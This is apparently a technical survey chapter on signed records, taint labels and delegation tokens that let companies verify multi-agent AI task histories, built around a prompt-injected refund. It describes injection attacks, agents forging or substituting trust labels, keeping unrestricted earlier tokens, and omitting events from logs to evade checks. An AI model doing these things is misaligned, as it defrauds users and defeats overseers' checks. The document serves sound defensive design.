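| Standing | individual draft of February 2026, expired on 29 August | individual draft of May 2026 with an expiry date of 11 November | active individual draft, version 03 of 6 October 2026, with a public software library |

All three are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). None is a working-group document. Nennemann's draft named the WIMSE group in its header, but the IETF's records list it as an individual submission.

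### A second signature on the hand-off

In the refund chain, B alone signs record 5, which states that the payment followed from A's delegation. Someone who steals B's key could sign a similar record for a payment that A never requested, and include the hash of any record from A that they have seen. Liu and Yu propose that both companies sign the link. The signed data includes the hash of A's record and all of B's record, so the thief would also need A's key.

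They tested this on a small workflow in which one agent found another over A2A, and the second agent called an MCP tool and wrote an answer with a local model. Each variant ran 30 times.

| Variant | Evidence per task | Mean time per task | Record made with only the second agent's stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 0 bytes | 770.8 ms | nothing to check |
| Hash chain signed by one side | 1,868 bytes | 826.2 ms | accepted |
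| Link signed by both sides | 2,096 bytes | 813.1 ms | rejected |

The variant with two signatures was faster than the variant with one, although it does more work, so differences this small are probably noise. The model took about 681 ms of each task. All three services ran on one laptop, so the timings exclude delays from the internet and from a partner's approval process.

A has to be online to sign the link, and if it refuses or doesn't answer in time, the delegation fails. B's record also includes the hash of its output, so A can sign only after B has produced that output. For the refund, the companies would have to treat B's request to C as the output, because otherwise A would sign after the money had been sent.

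IETF's *XAIP Receipts* (2026) is a draft for receipts that one or both parties can sign. It notes that even when both sign, the signatures don't establish that the recorded execution was correct or that the parties didn't collude.

### Checking the last sender or the full trace

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, measured what signed chains catch when an agent misbehaves. In their protocol, called Verified Execution Trace, a task passes from one independently run agent to the next. The message at step *i* is

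*m*ᵢ = (ID, *ts*ᵢ, *i*, *D*, *A*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ₊₁, *Q*_c, *Q*_r, *P*, *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁)).

Each message contains the task's identifier, the time, the step number, the deadline, the sender and the receiver. It also includes the work the sender completed (*Q*_c), the work that remains (*Q*_r), the list of agents allowed to take part and the hash of the previous message. The user signs the original request, each agent signs its own message, and the whole trace is sent with each message.

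The receiving agent can check the trace in two ways. With sender verification, it checks the sending agent's signature and the user's signed request. With full-trace verification, it checks every signature and every hash.

Laws and colleagues ran 13 attacks on groups of four agents solving 20 puzzles, with five trials each and one malicious agent per group. Four of the attacks altered something an earlier party had signed, such as the user's task or the list of completed work. Full-trace verification caught all four while the task was running. Without the protocol, rewriting the task always led to a wrong answer when the malicious agent took part, and tampering with the list of completed work did so in 43% of cases.

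With sender verification, an auditor must check the complete trace after the task, which would be too late to stop a payment. Laws and colleagues don't report a separate detection rate for this option. They found that both options add negligible time compared with the model calls, which account for most of the roughly 45 seconds a task takes, and they recommend full-trace verification as the default. When full-trace verification finds a broken link, it implicates both agents, because the check doesn't show whether the sender altered the message or the receiver is making a false accusation.

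In the other nine attacks, the malicious agent followed the protocol and signed its messages correctly. For these, a language model read the trace and named a culprit. It was right in 83% of cases when an agent had passed on a false intermediate result, and in 92% to 100% for the other attacks. Across all 13 attacks, the malicious agent was among those blamed 98% of the time. But the model's prompt specified that exactly one agent was malicious, so the results measure how well it picks the attacker from a small group and don't show how often it would accuse an agent after an honest task.

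The trace would have a large gap for the refund because it records what agents pass to each other, not each tool call. The customer's email would appear only if A's agent mentioned it. The messages also contain the full work instead of hashes, so later companies would see everything earlier ones had sent. The protocol is a research prototype. Laws and colleagues describe an extension for branches that merge, but their experiments used tasks that passed through one agent at a time.

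A dishonest agent can also sign two versions of the same step and send them to different partners. If both reach an auditor, they prove the agent cheated, because an honest agent signs only one message for each step. The protocol can't stop the agent from sending both versions.

### How fast the records grow

If each record takes *s* bytes and every message carries the whole chain, the message after step *n* carries *ns* bytes of records. All the messages together carry

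*s*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *s* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

With 500 bytes per record, this gives the following sizes.

| Steps | Records in the last message | Records in all messages together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 KB | 27.5 KB |
| 100 | 50 KB | 2.5 MB |
| 1,000 | 500 KB | 250 MB |

The assumed record size is realistic. An earlier paper, *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), puts a token with ten hops at about 4 to 8 KB and its verification time at under 2 milliseconds. An HDP token grows in proportion to the number of hops, but a store that keeps a full copy after each hop needs space that grows with *n*². The October draft lets the store keep only the new hop and the hash of the previous copy. This doesn't reduce the work of checking, because each hop's signature covers all the hops before it. By contrast, B has to process each record in a hash chain only once.

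A can also send just the newest record and let B fetch the others by their hashes. Each record is then sent only once, but B depends on A's server being available. ATP lets a verifier save effort by checking only the last few generations of records. That would be unsafe for the taint rule, because the email could be in an earlier generation that the verifier doesn't check.

The monitor's current state is enough for the rules that A and B share, so A could instead include that state in every signed record. B would then need only the newest record. B has to trust A's account of its own events either way, so it loses little by skipping the older records before a payment. An investigator would still want the older records afterwards, to see which email caused the taint.

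## Putting history into delegation tokens

C can ignore signed records sent alongside a request, but it already checks a token before it pays. If the token also showed that the task was tainted, or how much money had already been paid out, C could check B's authority and the task's history together. Most proposals for doing this with agents build on OAuth, the standard framework for giving software limited access to a service.

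### Access tokens and the `act` claim

To use C's payment tool, B's agent first gets an access token from an authorization server. The token is often a JSON Web Token that specifies its subject, the service it is for, the permitted actions (its scope) and an expiry time. The server signs the token, so C can check it without contacting the server. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use.

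An ordinary access token doesn't show that B is acting for somebody else. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way for B to trade a token it has received for one that works at the next service. B sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the party B is acting for, and can add an actor token, which represents B itself. If the server allows impersonation, the new token identifies only the subject, and C can't tell that B is involved. If the server allows delegation, the new token identifies both, and a field called `act` names B as the acting party. These fields can nest:

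```
{
  "sub": "customer-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "b-billing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "a-assistant" }
  }
}
```

Here B's agent is acting for the customer, and A's assistant acted before it. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the inner names are only informational, and that token exchange doesn't define how to preserve or validate the path. A June revision defines six profiles for doing so, which differ partly in how much of the path they disclose.

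The names can also be ambiguous, because A and B may each have an agent called `billing-1`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) therefore requires each `act` entry to identify the authority that assigned the name. In one example, an employee authorizes an agent to book a trip with another company's tool. The employer's server issues a signed grant that names the employee and the agent. The tool's authorization server checks the grant and issues its own token. The profile lets each company decide whose grants it trusts.

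Like any chain of callers, even a perfect `act` chain would leave out the customer's email.

### Ten requirements, and an exclusion

The draft *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, August 2026) lists what a solution for delegation between organizations should provide but does not propose one.

| | Requirement | What it would mean in the refund |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Authority can only narrow at each step, and the receiver can verify this from what it receives | C can see that B has no more authority than A gave it |
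| R2 | The receiver can verify authority from another organization without an agreement made for that interaction | C can check a token that originated at A, even if A and C have no contract |
| R3 | The decision needs no live call to the originating organization | C doesn't contact A before it pays |
| R4 | The presenter proves that it controls the key tied to the authority | a gateway that copies B's token can't use it |
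| R5 | Intermediaries can't change whom the agent acts for | B can't substitute another customer |
| R6 | The agent's authority and the principal's entitlements must both permit the action | B's agent may send refunds, and this customer is owed one |
| R7 | The receiver can verify revocations offline, with a limit on how old its information may be | C refuses if its list of revoked tokens is out of date |
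| R8 | Each party's records resist undetected changes and fit together | an investigator can combine the three companies' records |
| R9 | The solution works with existing identity and message formats | the companies keep A2A and MCP |
| R10 | Designated actions need a person's approval of the exact action when it happens | a manager approves $300 to one account, and C honours the approval once |

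R10 comes closest to the refund rules and would enforce the order rule. A delegating agent can add an approval requirement but never remove one, and a receiver that doesn't recognize the requirement must refuse the action. The approval has to cover the action's arguments, so B couldn't use an approval for the customer's old account to pay the new one. An approval counts as used only when C admits the payment, so a refusal caused by a technical error doesn't use it up.

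None of the ten requirements covers taint. Reece excludes the misuse of authority that an agent legitimately holds and gives prompt injection as an example. This is a reasonable boundary for work on delegation, since a token specifies what an agent may do, and an injected instruction often calls for an action the token permits. But a system could then meet R1 to R9 in full and still send the fraudulent refund.

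Reece also assumes that the agent has no other way to act. If B's agent has a stored password for C's service, a narrowed token doesn't limit what the agent can do there.

### Transaction Tokens for Agents, step by step

A transaction token is a short-lived JSON Web Token that carries the context of one request through a company's internal services. The company's gateway exchanges the caller's access token for a transaction token, which the internal services use to decide what to allow. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft of the IETF's OAuth working group, describes the basic format. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft, adds a field called `agentic_ctx` with information about the chain of agents. Version 03 of Raut's draft appeared in October.

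Raut's example has an outside assistant and an internal billing agent, so it fits A and B closely.

1. A's assistant calls B's gateway with an access token that names the customer as subject and the assistant in `act`.
2. The gateway sends the access token to B's token service and asks for a transaction token.
3. The token service looks up the assistant in B's register of agents and issues the first token, with a hop count of 1.
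4. The gateway passes the token to B's billing agent.
5. The billing agent needs another of B's services, such as the ledger, so it asks the token service for a replacement.
6. The token service looks up the billing agent and issues a token with a hop count of 2.
7. The ledger checks the signature and applies its own policy, for example by refusing requests that have passed through more than three agents.

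The two tokens would differ as follows.

| Field | Rule for a replacement | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | never changes | customer | customer |
| `act` | never changes | A's assistant | A's assistant |
| `txn`, the transaction's identifier | never changes | abc-123-xyz | abc-123-xyz |
| `aud`, the trust domain | never changes | B | B |
| `scope` | can only narrow | billing.process | billing.process |
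| `req_wl`, the programs that asked for a token | gains the new requester | gateway | gateway, billing agent |
| `originator` | never changes | A's assistant | A's assistant |
| `proximate_agent` | becomes the requesting agent | A's assistant | billing agent |
| `hop_count` | rises by one | 1 | 2 |
| `min_assurance_level` (optional) | can only fall | low | low |

The last four rows belong to `agentic_ctx`. An assurance level is a company's rating of an agent, and each company defines its own scale. If *m* is the level in the current token and *a* is the new agent's rating, the replacement contains

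*m*′ = min(*m*, *a*).

B's billing agent may be rated "high", but the result stays "low" because A's assistant started the chain. Without this rule, an unverified outside agent could get past the ledger's checks by sending its request through a trusted internal agent. Raut calls this identity laundering.

### How the refund gets through

B's ledger would receive the same token if A's assistant had never read the email, because its fields identify agents but don't record actions or data.

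B's register assigns an assurance level to an agent, not a task, so the level can't show whether a task is tainted, although both level and taint can only get worse as a task continues. A's assistant is rated "low" whether it has read a fraudulent email or only A's own database. If the ledger refused everything marked "low", it would refuse all of A's refunds, even those a manager had approved, because approval can't raise the level. The ledger can't apply the count rule either, because each refund enters B through a separate request and gets its own `txn`, so the payments have no common identifier by which to add them up.

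B could add the missing facts itself. Tulshibagwale and colleagues provide a field, `tctx`, for details that stay fixed while a request moves through the company, and a replacement token may add values if it doesn't widen the permitted actions. If A's message carries a taint mark, B's token service could copy it into `tctx` together with the amount and the account. No internal service could then change these values without breaking the signature. But recipients must ignore any claims they don't understand, so a service that nobody has updated would ignore the taint mark and pay, whereas R10 requires it to refuse.

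The token is also of little use to C. Each trust domain has exactly one logical token service, and nobody outside the domain may accept its tokens. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026) describes how a company could exchange a transaction token for a grant that crosses the boundary. *Cross-domain Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Ni, 2026) proposes a mechanism for carrying the context across several domains. Either way, C would need a reason to trust what B's token service reports about events at A. The hop count also restarts at each boundary, so B's token service sets it to 1 for A's assistant even if five other agents at A worked on the request.

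Inside B, the hop count can be too low for another reason. Tulshibagwale and colleagues tell services to pass a transaction token on unchanged. Raut instead asks agents to obtain a replacement before they call anyone else, but requires this only where policies depend on the hop count or the assurance level. If B's billing agent forwards the first token, the ledger receives a token that shows one hop and names A's assistant as the latest agent. Even if the billing agent were rated "unverified", the token would still show "low". Raut warns that the hop count is only a lower bound unless replacement is mandatory. The ledger can catch some of these cases by comparing `proximate_agent` with the authenticated identity of its caller, but only if agents call it directly.

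When a token leaves the trust domain, B's token service must strip the address of its agent register and any other internal identifiers. This protects B's privacy, but a taint mark that names an internal mailbox would probably have to be removed too. B should therefore translate its marks into labels it has agreed with C before the token service removes them. Raut also recommends that the token service log every exchange, which would help an investigation (see "Reconstructing events from several organizations' logs").

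### Keeping token exchange away from the model

Raut divides an agent into an inference layer, which runs the model, and an infrastructure layer, which does the job of the mediation layer. Only the infrastructure layer may obtain or exchange tokens. The model must not have token exchange as a tool, and its output must be validated before it goes into an exchange request. Tokens must also stay out of the model's context and output.

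If A's model could see a bearer token, hidden instructions in the customer's email could tell it to include the token in its reply. If the model controlled the exchange, the instructions could tell it to ask for a wider scope or skip a replacement that would lower the assurance level. When the infrastructure layer runs the exchange outside the model's reach, it follows the same procedure whatever the model writes. Developers can put this layer in a wrapper around the model, in a network proxy, or in a separate process next to the agent.

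The same applies to taint. A's mediation layer detects when the assistant reads the email, so it can send the mark to the token service without input from the model. But C can't tell from a token whether A or B isolates its model. Raut recommends evidence from outside the token, such as hardware attestation.

### Tokens that their holders can narrow

With token exchange, every new restriction requires a request to the authorization server. Some other formats let the holder add restrictions offline. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) explains and uses one such format, the macaroon. A macaroon's restrictions are called caveats, and they are protected with HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key.

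Suppose C issues a macaroon to A for sending refunds, using a secret *k* that only C knows. A adds two caveats before it passes the macaroon to B:

*σ*₀ = HMAC(*k*, "refunds for A, token 123")

*σ*₁ = HMAC(*σ*₀, "at most $300")

*σ*₂ = HMAC(*σ*₁, "only to account X")

B receives the three texts and *σ*₂. It can add another caveat by using *σ*₂ as the key for the next HMAC. It can't remove "only to account X", because that would require *σ*₁, which it can't compute from *σ*₂. C repeats the calculation from *k* and compares the result with the value it received. C then checks that the payment satisfies every caveat.

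Anyone who can check a macaroon in this way can also create one, because both tasks require *k*. This is harmless if C is both issuer and verifier, and *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) recommends macaroons for that kind of service. But if A were the issuer, A would have to share its secret with C, and C could then make tokens in A's name.

Biscuit, another token format, avoids this with public-key signatures. Each holder appends a signed block, and anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the chain. The blocks can contain rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. However, the signatures take longer to compute and the tokens are larger. Two drafts aim for a similar result with formats closer to ordinary OAuth. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) proposes a way to meet R1. Niyikiza's *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (2026) describes tokens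 that list the tools an agent may use and the arguments it may pass.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, uses Biscuit as the basis for a protocol that works with both A2A and MCP. The token travels in an A2A task's metadata or in an HTTP header on an MCP call. It has three kinds of block:

- **Authority block:** the person or system that starts the task sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations.
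- **Delegation block:** each agent that passes the task on names the next agent, can narrow the limits and gives a reason.
- **Completion block:** the agent that did the work can report the outcome, a hash of the result and the cost.

In one of Prakash's examples, the budget starts at $5.00. An orchestrating agent passes on $0.50 and permission to search and browse, and a research agent then passes on $0.10 and permission to search. The last agent reports that it spent $0.03. If any agent tried to pass on more than it had received, verification would fail.

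Some of this is history, but it doesn't help much with the refund rules. A verifier checks only that the reason in a delegation block isn't empty, so "customer refund" would pass whether or not an email had changed the account. The completion block is optional and comes after the payment. By default it is the agent's own report, although the delegating agent or an outside party can add a confirmation. The budget is a ceiling written into one token, and verifiers don't add up what the agent has spent, so C would still have to keep a running total to enforce the $500 cap.

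The protocol is fast. A token with five delegations took at most 0.75 milliseconds to verify. In ten runs with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, extending and verifying the token took 2.35 milliseconds of an average total of 2.75 seconds. The tests ran on a single computer, so they exclude delays between companies. Each delegation block adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token.

Prakash also ran six attacks 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. The attacks included expired tokens, altered tokens and attempts to use a forbidden tool. Ordinary signed JSON Web Tokens stopped four of the six. The other two, a delegation beyond the maximum depth and an empty reason, break rules that ordinary tokens don't have. None of the attacks involved a valid token held by a manipulated agent, and Prakash says the protocol doesn't protect against misuse within the granted scope.

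### Missing restrictions and missing tokens

Veski and colleagues' CAPMAS uses macaroons among agents that share a central identity server. Adding one caveat took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 milliseconds for token exchange. The difference hardly matters at present, because a full request took 10.8 seconds on average, and model calls took about 10 of those seconds.

CAPMAS's handling of forgotten restrictions is more useful for the refund. Every agent must state which actions it still permits, and the server allows only those that appear in all the statements. Veski and colleagues decided against caveats that forbid particular actions, because a faulty agent that left one out would give later agents too much authority. A taint mark is that kind of caveat. C could reduce the danger by requiring each agent to add either "clean" or "tainted" and refusing any token that lacks a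 statement. If a software fault at A then left out the statement, C would block the refund instead of letting it through. A dishonest A could still write "clean", but if the token used Biscuit-style signatures, A would have signed a false statement instead of leaving something out.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) keeps most of the history out of the token. A policy engine outside the model examines each proposed tool call and issues a token only if the call passes. Under the paper's banking policy, an agent can get a token to send money only if it already holds one for checking the balance. The engine also refuses if the recipient's details come solely from untrusted content. The token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. In tests with GPT-5.4, which ran two prompt-injection benchmarks once each, no attack succeeded.

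If A ran such an engine and C accepted its tokens, C wouldn't need to see the email or even a taint mark, because a token's existence would imply that A had checked the history. But C would have to trust A's engine, A's policy and the labels A puts on its data.

### A dishonest holder keeps the earlier copy

Taint seems to suit tokens whose permissions can only be narrowed. When A's assistant reads the email, A could add the caveat "pay only with an approval given after 10:00:02" to its macaroon. B and C couldn't remove the caveat, and a manager could satisfy it later by approving the payment, without anyone widening the token's permissions.

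But A had a valid macaroon before it added the caveat, and it can keep a copy. Let *P*(*S*) be the set of actions that a token with restrictions *S* permits. Adding a restriction *r* can only shrink this set, so a holder with both copies can perform

*P*(*S*) ∪ *P*(*S* ∪ {*r*}) = *P*(*S*).

A can still pass the earlier copy of the token to B, and C will accept it because it looks just like a token from a task that never read an email.

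Narrowing does protect against B if B receives only the narrowed macaroon, because adding a caveat replaces the previous HMAC value and B can't work back to the broader token. In Niyikiza's format, by contrast, the parent tokens remain valid, as Neil Madden pointed out in June 2026 when he commented on the draft on the OAuth mailing list. He asked what would stop an agent further down the chain from using one of them.

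In reply, Niki Niyikiza (2026) explained that each token is tied to its holder's key, so an agent that copies its parent's token can't use it without the parent's key. The parent deliberately keeps its own authority, because an orchestrating agent may need to give different permissions to several other agents. Veski and colleagues have agents keep their broader macaroons for the same reason. Both designs therefore stop B from using A's earlier token, but A can still use it.

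*Vouchsafe* (2026), a design for checking delegations offline, is vulnerable to omissions, just as an action history is. An agent gains nothing by withholding a grant, but if a revocation never reaches the verifier, the verifier may keep accepting the earlier delegation. A taint mark is like a revocation in this respect, because C depends on A to deliver it.

### What the remedies can fix

Four remedies could help with the earlier copy, but each assumes that somebody handles the token honestly.

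| Remedy | Compromised model at A | Tampering intermediary | Dishonest A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer replaces the token and cancels the old one | works if A's mediation layer reports the taint | may delay the report or the cancellation | doesn't report the taint |
| Short lifetime | limits misuse if the model obtains a token | limits how long a stolen copy works | uses the earlier copy before it expires |
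| Single use | limits how often the model can use a token | can't reuse a copy after A or B has used it, but might use it first | uses the earlier copy first |
| A's mediation layer holds the token's key | works, since the model can't use the earlier copy | works, since a stolen copy is useless without the key | controls the mediation layer and the key |

A replacement from the issuer helps only if the old token stops working, but under OAuth token exchange the old token normally stays valid. Jones and colleagues allow for exceptions such as one-time tokens, but leave these to each token type. With transaction tokens, an agent can likewise obtain a replacement with a hop count of 2 and then present the earlier token with a hop count of 1.

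*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) gives one trusted service control over every delegation. Only the service can sign tokens. It never widens their scope, and it carries the original policy constraints forward. For high-risk tools, the service must also approve each call as it happens, so a cancelled chain stops working immediately. Three independent companies would have to agree on who runs such a service. Even then, the service would have no record of the customer's email unless A's software reported it or A received its mail through the service.

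Even a short-lived token can last long enough for an attack. In the refund's signed records, B pays 13 seconds after A's assistant reads the email. The transaction token in Raut's example lasts five minutes, and even a 30-second token issued just before the email arrived would still be valid when B paid. Much shorter lifetimes would block legitimate refunds whenever a model or network was slow.

Single use is better suited to the count rule. If C issues A a token for one $300 refund and records its identifier, a second payment with any copy of that token fails. C needs access to these records wherever it accepts payments. Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible when several instances of a service share no state. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* combines narrowing with a limit on uses and a way to trace violations. Tracing could help C recover money or penalize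 A later, but the taint rule would already have failed if A made its single payment with the unrestricted copy.

Keeping the key in the mediation layer is probably the most useful remedy for honest companies. It protects against a compromised model and, with proof of possession, also makes stolen copies of the token useless. The mediation layer should still delete the earlier token, or at least always present the most restricted one, so that a software fault doesn't put the earlier one back in use.

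C can remove the problem for its own payments by adding the restriction when it issues the token. If every refund macaroon starts with the caveat "pay only with an approval for this amount and account", A never has an unrestricted copy to keep. The drawback is that refunds from clean tasks need approval too. C could make an exception for accounts it has already paid for the same customer, which it can check in its own records. In the refund example, C would then stop the payment to the new account without knowing anything about the email. If A is dishonest, it could still invent the approval, unless the approver signs with a key that A doesn't control.

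## Checking a history that arrives

Suppose A attaches records 1 to 3 of the refund chain to its first request, and adds a label, a sequence number and the task's identifier to each record. B's mediation layer must then decide which state B's monitor should start in. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, propose that a receiving organization check such evidence in stages, and passing one stage doesn't imply passing the next. A record can be authentic and unaltered but still come from a company that B doesn't believe, or contain too little information to justify a payment. Li and Xia have not built or tested their design.

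### From signature to decision

For the refund, B's procedure could have seven steps.

| Step | What B does | Result for the first refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the signer | looks up the key in its own list of partners' keys | the key belongs to A's mediation layer |
| 2. Check signatures and freshness | verifies each signature, the key's status, the named recipient and the dates, and looks for repeats | all valid and new |
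| 3. Check links and completeness | follows the hashes, compares the message with its hash in record 3, and looks for missing numbers | everything matches, with no gaps |
| 4. Decide which claims to believe | consults its agreement with A | believes A's report of the email |
| 5. Translate the labels | applies the mapping table | `untrusted` becomes `unchecked`, from A's customer email |
| 6. Set the monitor's state | combines A's history with B's own records | tainted, unapproved, $0 |
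| 7. Allow, ask a person or refuse | runs the payment through the monitor | no transition, so B asks A for an approval |

Nennemann's draft on Execution Context Tokens sets a fixed order for the technical checks. The receiver first confirms that the signing algorithm is on its own list, since the sender writes the header that names the algorithm. It then checks the signature and key, and after those the recipient, dates and links. It should reject a token dated more than 30 seconds in the future. If an earlier record is still on its way, the receiver can wait for it, but must not treat the later record as verified. The receiver should also reject links to records from a different workflow. In the refund case, this would stop A's history from including an approval for another customer.

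A key or an approval may be valid at the time of an event but no longer valid when the receiver checks it. According to Li and Xia, the receiver has to establish its status at both times. If A's refund manager changes jobs on Wednesday, Monday's approval may still count, and B's policy should decide in advance whether it does.

Step 4 depends on B's judgement of A, which cryptography can't supply. Under WEXP, a draft published through the IETF, how strong a claim a record can make depends on the available evidence and where in the system the record's author obtained it. A's mediation layer fetched the email, so it is well placed to report that the assistant read it. But it is a poor source for how much C has paid out, because other companies also send C requests, so B should rely on its own payment records or C's. A second signature may not help, because neither signer has necessarily observed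 every field, as the IETF draft on XAIP receipts warns.

As with hints from tool servers, B can accept a warning from A at little risk, but to accept A's claim that a task is clean or that a manager has approved the payment, it first needs an agreement that covers such claims.

In step 6, B's monitor keeps its existing restrictions for the task. An incoming history can add taint, but it can't remove any unless it contains an approval that B accepts.

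Suppose A's manager now reads the email, checks the new account with the customer and approves $300. A sends a new record with the approval, which names the amount and the account. B repeats the steps, its monitor moves to "clean, approved, $0", and B pays. When the second refund arrives with the same task identifier, B's monitor has already recorded a total of $300. It blocks the second payment even if a manager has approved it too, because the total would reach $600. In the original example, B's monitor allowed both payments.

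When B calls C's payment tool, C can run the same procedure, but B is then the signer, and the most important events happened at A. C must either believe B's account of those events or check A's own records, which A would have to address to C as well.

When a check fails, B should log the exact reason and return only a general error. Nennemann warns that an attacker could learn from a detailed message whether a particular earlier task exists.

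### Four faults in a label

A label can be wrong in four ways, and each gets past a different part of the procedure.

| Fault | Example in the refund | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged label | a gateway changes `untrusted` to `trusted` | the signature check |
| Stripped label | a gateway deletes the label | a rule that data without a label is never clean |
| Substitution | A's compromised model attaches the genuine `trusted` label of A's price list to the refund | a record of what influenced the request, kept outside the model's control |
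| Omission | A's operators leave the email out of the history | nothing within the history; B needs evidence from elsewhere |

Substitution is easy to overlook because every signature is valid. IETF's *Session-Bound Agent Identity* (2026) describes the same problem with identities, which it calls "context diversion", where each component verifies correctly but together they authenticate the wrong session, task or agent. If A signs the label together with a hash of the message, B can detect by itself whether a gateway has moved the label to a different message. But this doesn't help if A's software let the model choose the label before signing.

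### Testing signatures against a ledger

In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues measured which protections stop which faults. They placed a software layer between a group of agents and their MCP tools. It works as follows:

1. When a tool returns data, the layer creates a label that says whether the data is trusted and which earlier data it depends on. It protects the label with an HMAC, the keyed hash that macaroons also use.
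2. The layer stores the label in a ledger that the agents can't edit. If the data is untrusted, the layer also marks the agent's context. The agent receives only an identifier for the label.
3. Before a critical call, such as sending an email or making a payment, the layer looks up the identifiers that the agent presents and follows their dependencies. It blocks the call if it finds an invalid HMAC, a missing record or untrusted data, or if the context itself is marked.

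The main test used 24 payloads, each an instruction to export secrets, hidden in an image in an email. The agent receives the instruction when a tool extracts it. All 24 succeeded without a defence. A keyword filter and a pattern filter each let through 15 (62.5%), but Yocam and colleagues had designed the payloads to evade such filters. The layer blocked all 24, as did a simpler taint tracker with unsigned labels. The layer's extra protection therefore matters only when somebody tampers with the labels.

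To test that, they switched off one component at a time and ran three attacks. In the first, the agents passed on the labels honestly. In the second, a compromised agent presented a genuine `trusted` label from an unrelated configuration file. In the third, a relay forged a `trusted` label and sent it to a verifier in another trust domain, which had no access to the ledger.

| Version | Labels passed on honestly | Substitution | Forged label sent to another domain |
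|---|---|---|---|
| Complete layer | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Without marking extracted data as untrusted | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Without the HMAC | blocked | blocked | succeeded |
| Without the ledger and context marks | blocked | succeeded | blocked |
| Without a check before critical calls | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |

Signatures and an independently kept ledger therefore catch different faults. The HMAC check detects a forged label but passes a genuine label taken from unrelated data. The ledger reveals that substitution because it still contains the untrusted data that the agent left out, but only a verifier with access to the ledger can use it.

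In the relay tests, labels remained valid after one, three, five and ten honest hand-offs. The layer blocked the critical call when a relay rewrote the data, changed the label or removed the HMAC. When the HMAC was removed, there was nothing left to check, so the block depended on the rule that a critical call without a valid label must fail.

The tests of other domains covered forgery but not substitution. Like the distant verifier, B can't look into A's ledger, so it couldn't tell from a valid code alone that a label belongs to unrelated data. A's mediation layer therefore has to consult the ledger itself, combine the labels of everything that influenced the request, and sign the result together with the outgoing message. B then has to trust that A's software did this correctly, which is reasonable if only A's model is compromised.

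The checks took little time. Creating and verifying one label took about 17 microseconds, compared with 11 milliseconds for a tool call. The full check before a critical call took 0.07 milliseconds with ten linked records, 0.68 milliseconds with 100 and 6.6 milliseconds with 1,000. The layer also blocked one of three legitimate tasks, a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. An authorized endorsement of that number let the payment through, so all three tasks were completed, while the attack from the same source stayed blocked. Three tasks are too few to estimate how often legitimate work would be blocked in a real company.

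### What the tests leave open

The agents ran on one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, but the choice of model doesn't affect whether the layer blocks a call, because the layer follows fixed rules and ignores the model's reasoning. The results therefore show only that the rules gave the intended verdict in the cases tested, on a single testbed. They don't measure how often a current model would obey the hidden instructions.

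The layer also depends on a list of tools whose output counts as untrusted. When Yocam and colleagues left an extraction tool off the list, its output counted as trusted and the attack succeeded, while listing a harmless tool made the layer block legitimate work. Their list covers tools that decode hidden or encoded content, so it wouldn't include an ordinary mailbox tool. To protect the refund, A would have to add that tool, or the customer's plain-text email would count as trusted. Like any such layer, it also can't detect influence that travels through a channel it doesn't mediate.

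The HMAC is unsuitable between companies because, as *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, 2015) explains, the receiver needs the same secret key as the sender. Macaroons have the same problem. A dishonest B could create a `trusted` label for the refund and tell C that it came from A, and neither C nor an investigator with the key could tell which company had created it. Yocam and colleagues mention public-key signatures as an option for tools on several hosts, and say that the rest of the method stays the same. Nennemann's draft forbids shared-key algorithms altogether. Public-key signatures would probably take longer than the 17 microseconds measured for the HMAC, but still very little time compared with a model call.

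### Why signatures can't show that nothing happened

Neither the signature nor the ledger protects B if A's operators leave out the email. The argument for this has three premises:

1. B's check depends only on what B receives. Signatures and hashes show who signed those records and that nobody has changed them since.
2. "This task read nothing untrusted" is a claim about every event in the task, including any event for which B has no record.
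3. A can read the email without producing a record that reaches B, and can send B exactly what it would have sent if there had been no email.

Two pasts are possible, one with the email and one without. B receives the same bytes in both (third premise), so its check gives the same verdict in both (first premise). But the claim is true in one and false in the other (second premise). A check that accepts the claim will therefore be wrong in one of them, so signatures alone can't establish the claim.

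Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a general version of this. In Zhao's model, a company may omit actions from its own log but never invents any, and outside parties keep accurate records. If a forbidden action could have taken place without changing those outside records, no reliable check can confirm that every action complied with the policy. This remains true even if the company signs its log, hash-chains the entries and deposits checkpoints of the log with an independent party.

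The new bank account in the request doesn't prove that there was an email, because A could have sent the same request if the customer had changed the account on A's website.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated the problem on a working agent. They added a hash chain to the record that the coding tool aider keeps of its runs, then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a model reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28. Omissions also happened without any attack. SWE-agent, another coding tool, sometimes rejected a model's reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the records looked complete. An honest A could therefore send an incomplete history without knowing it.

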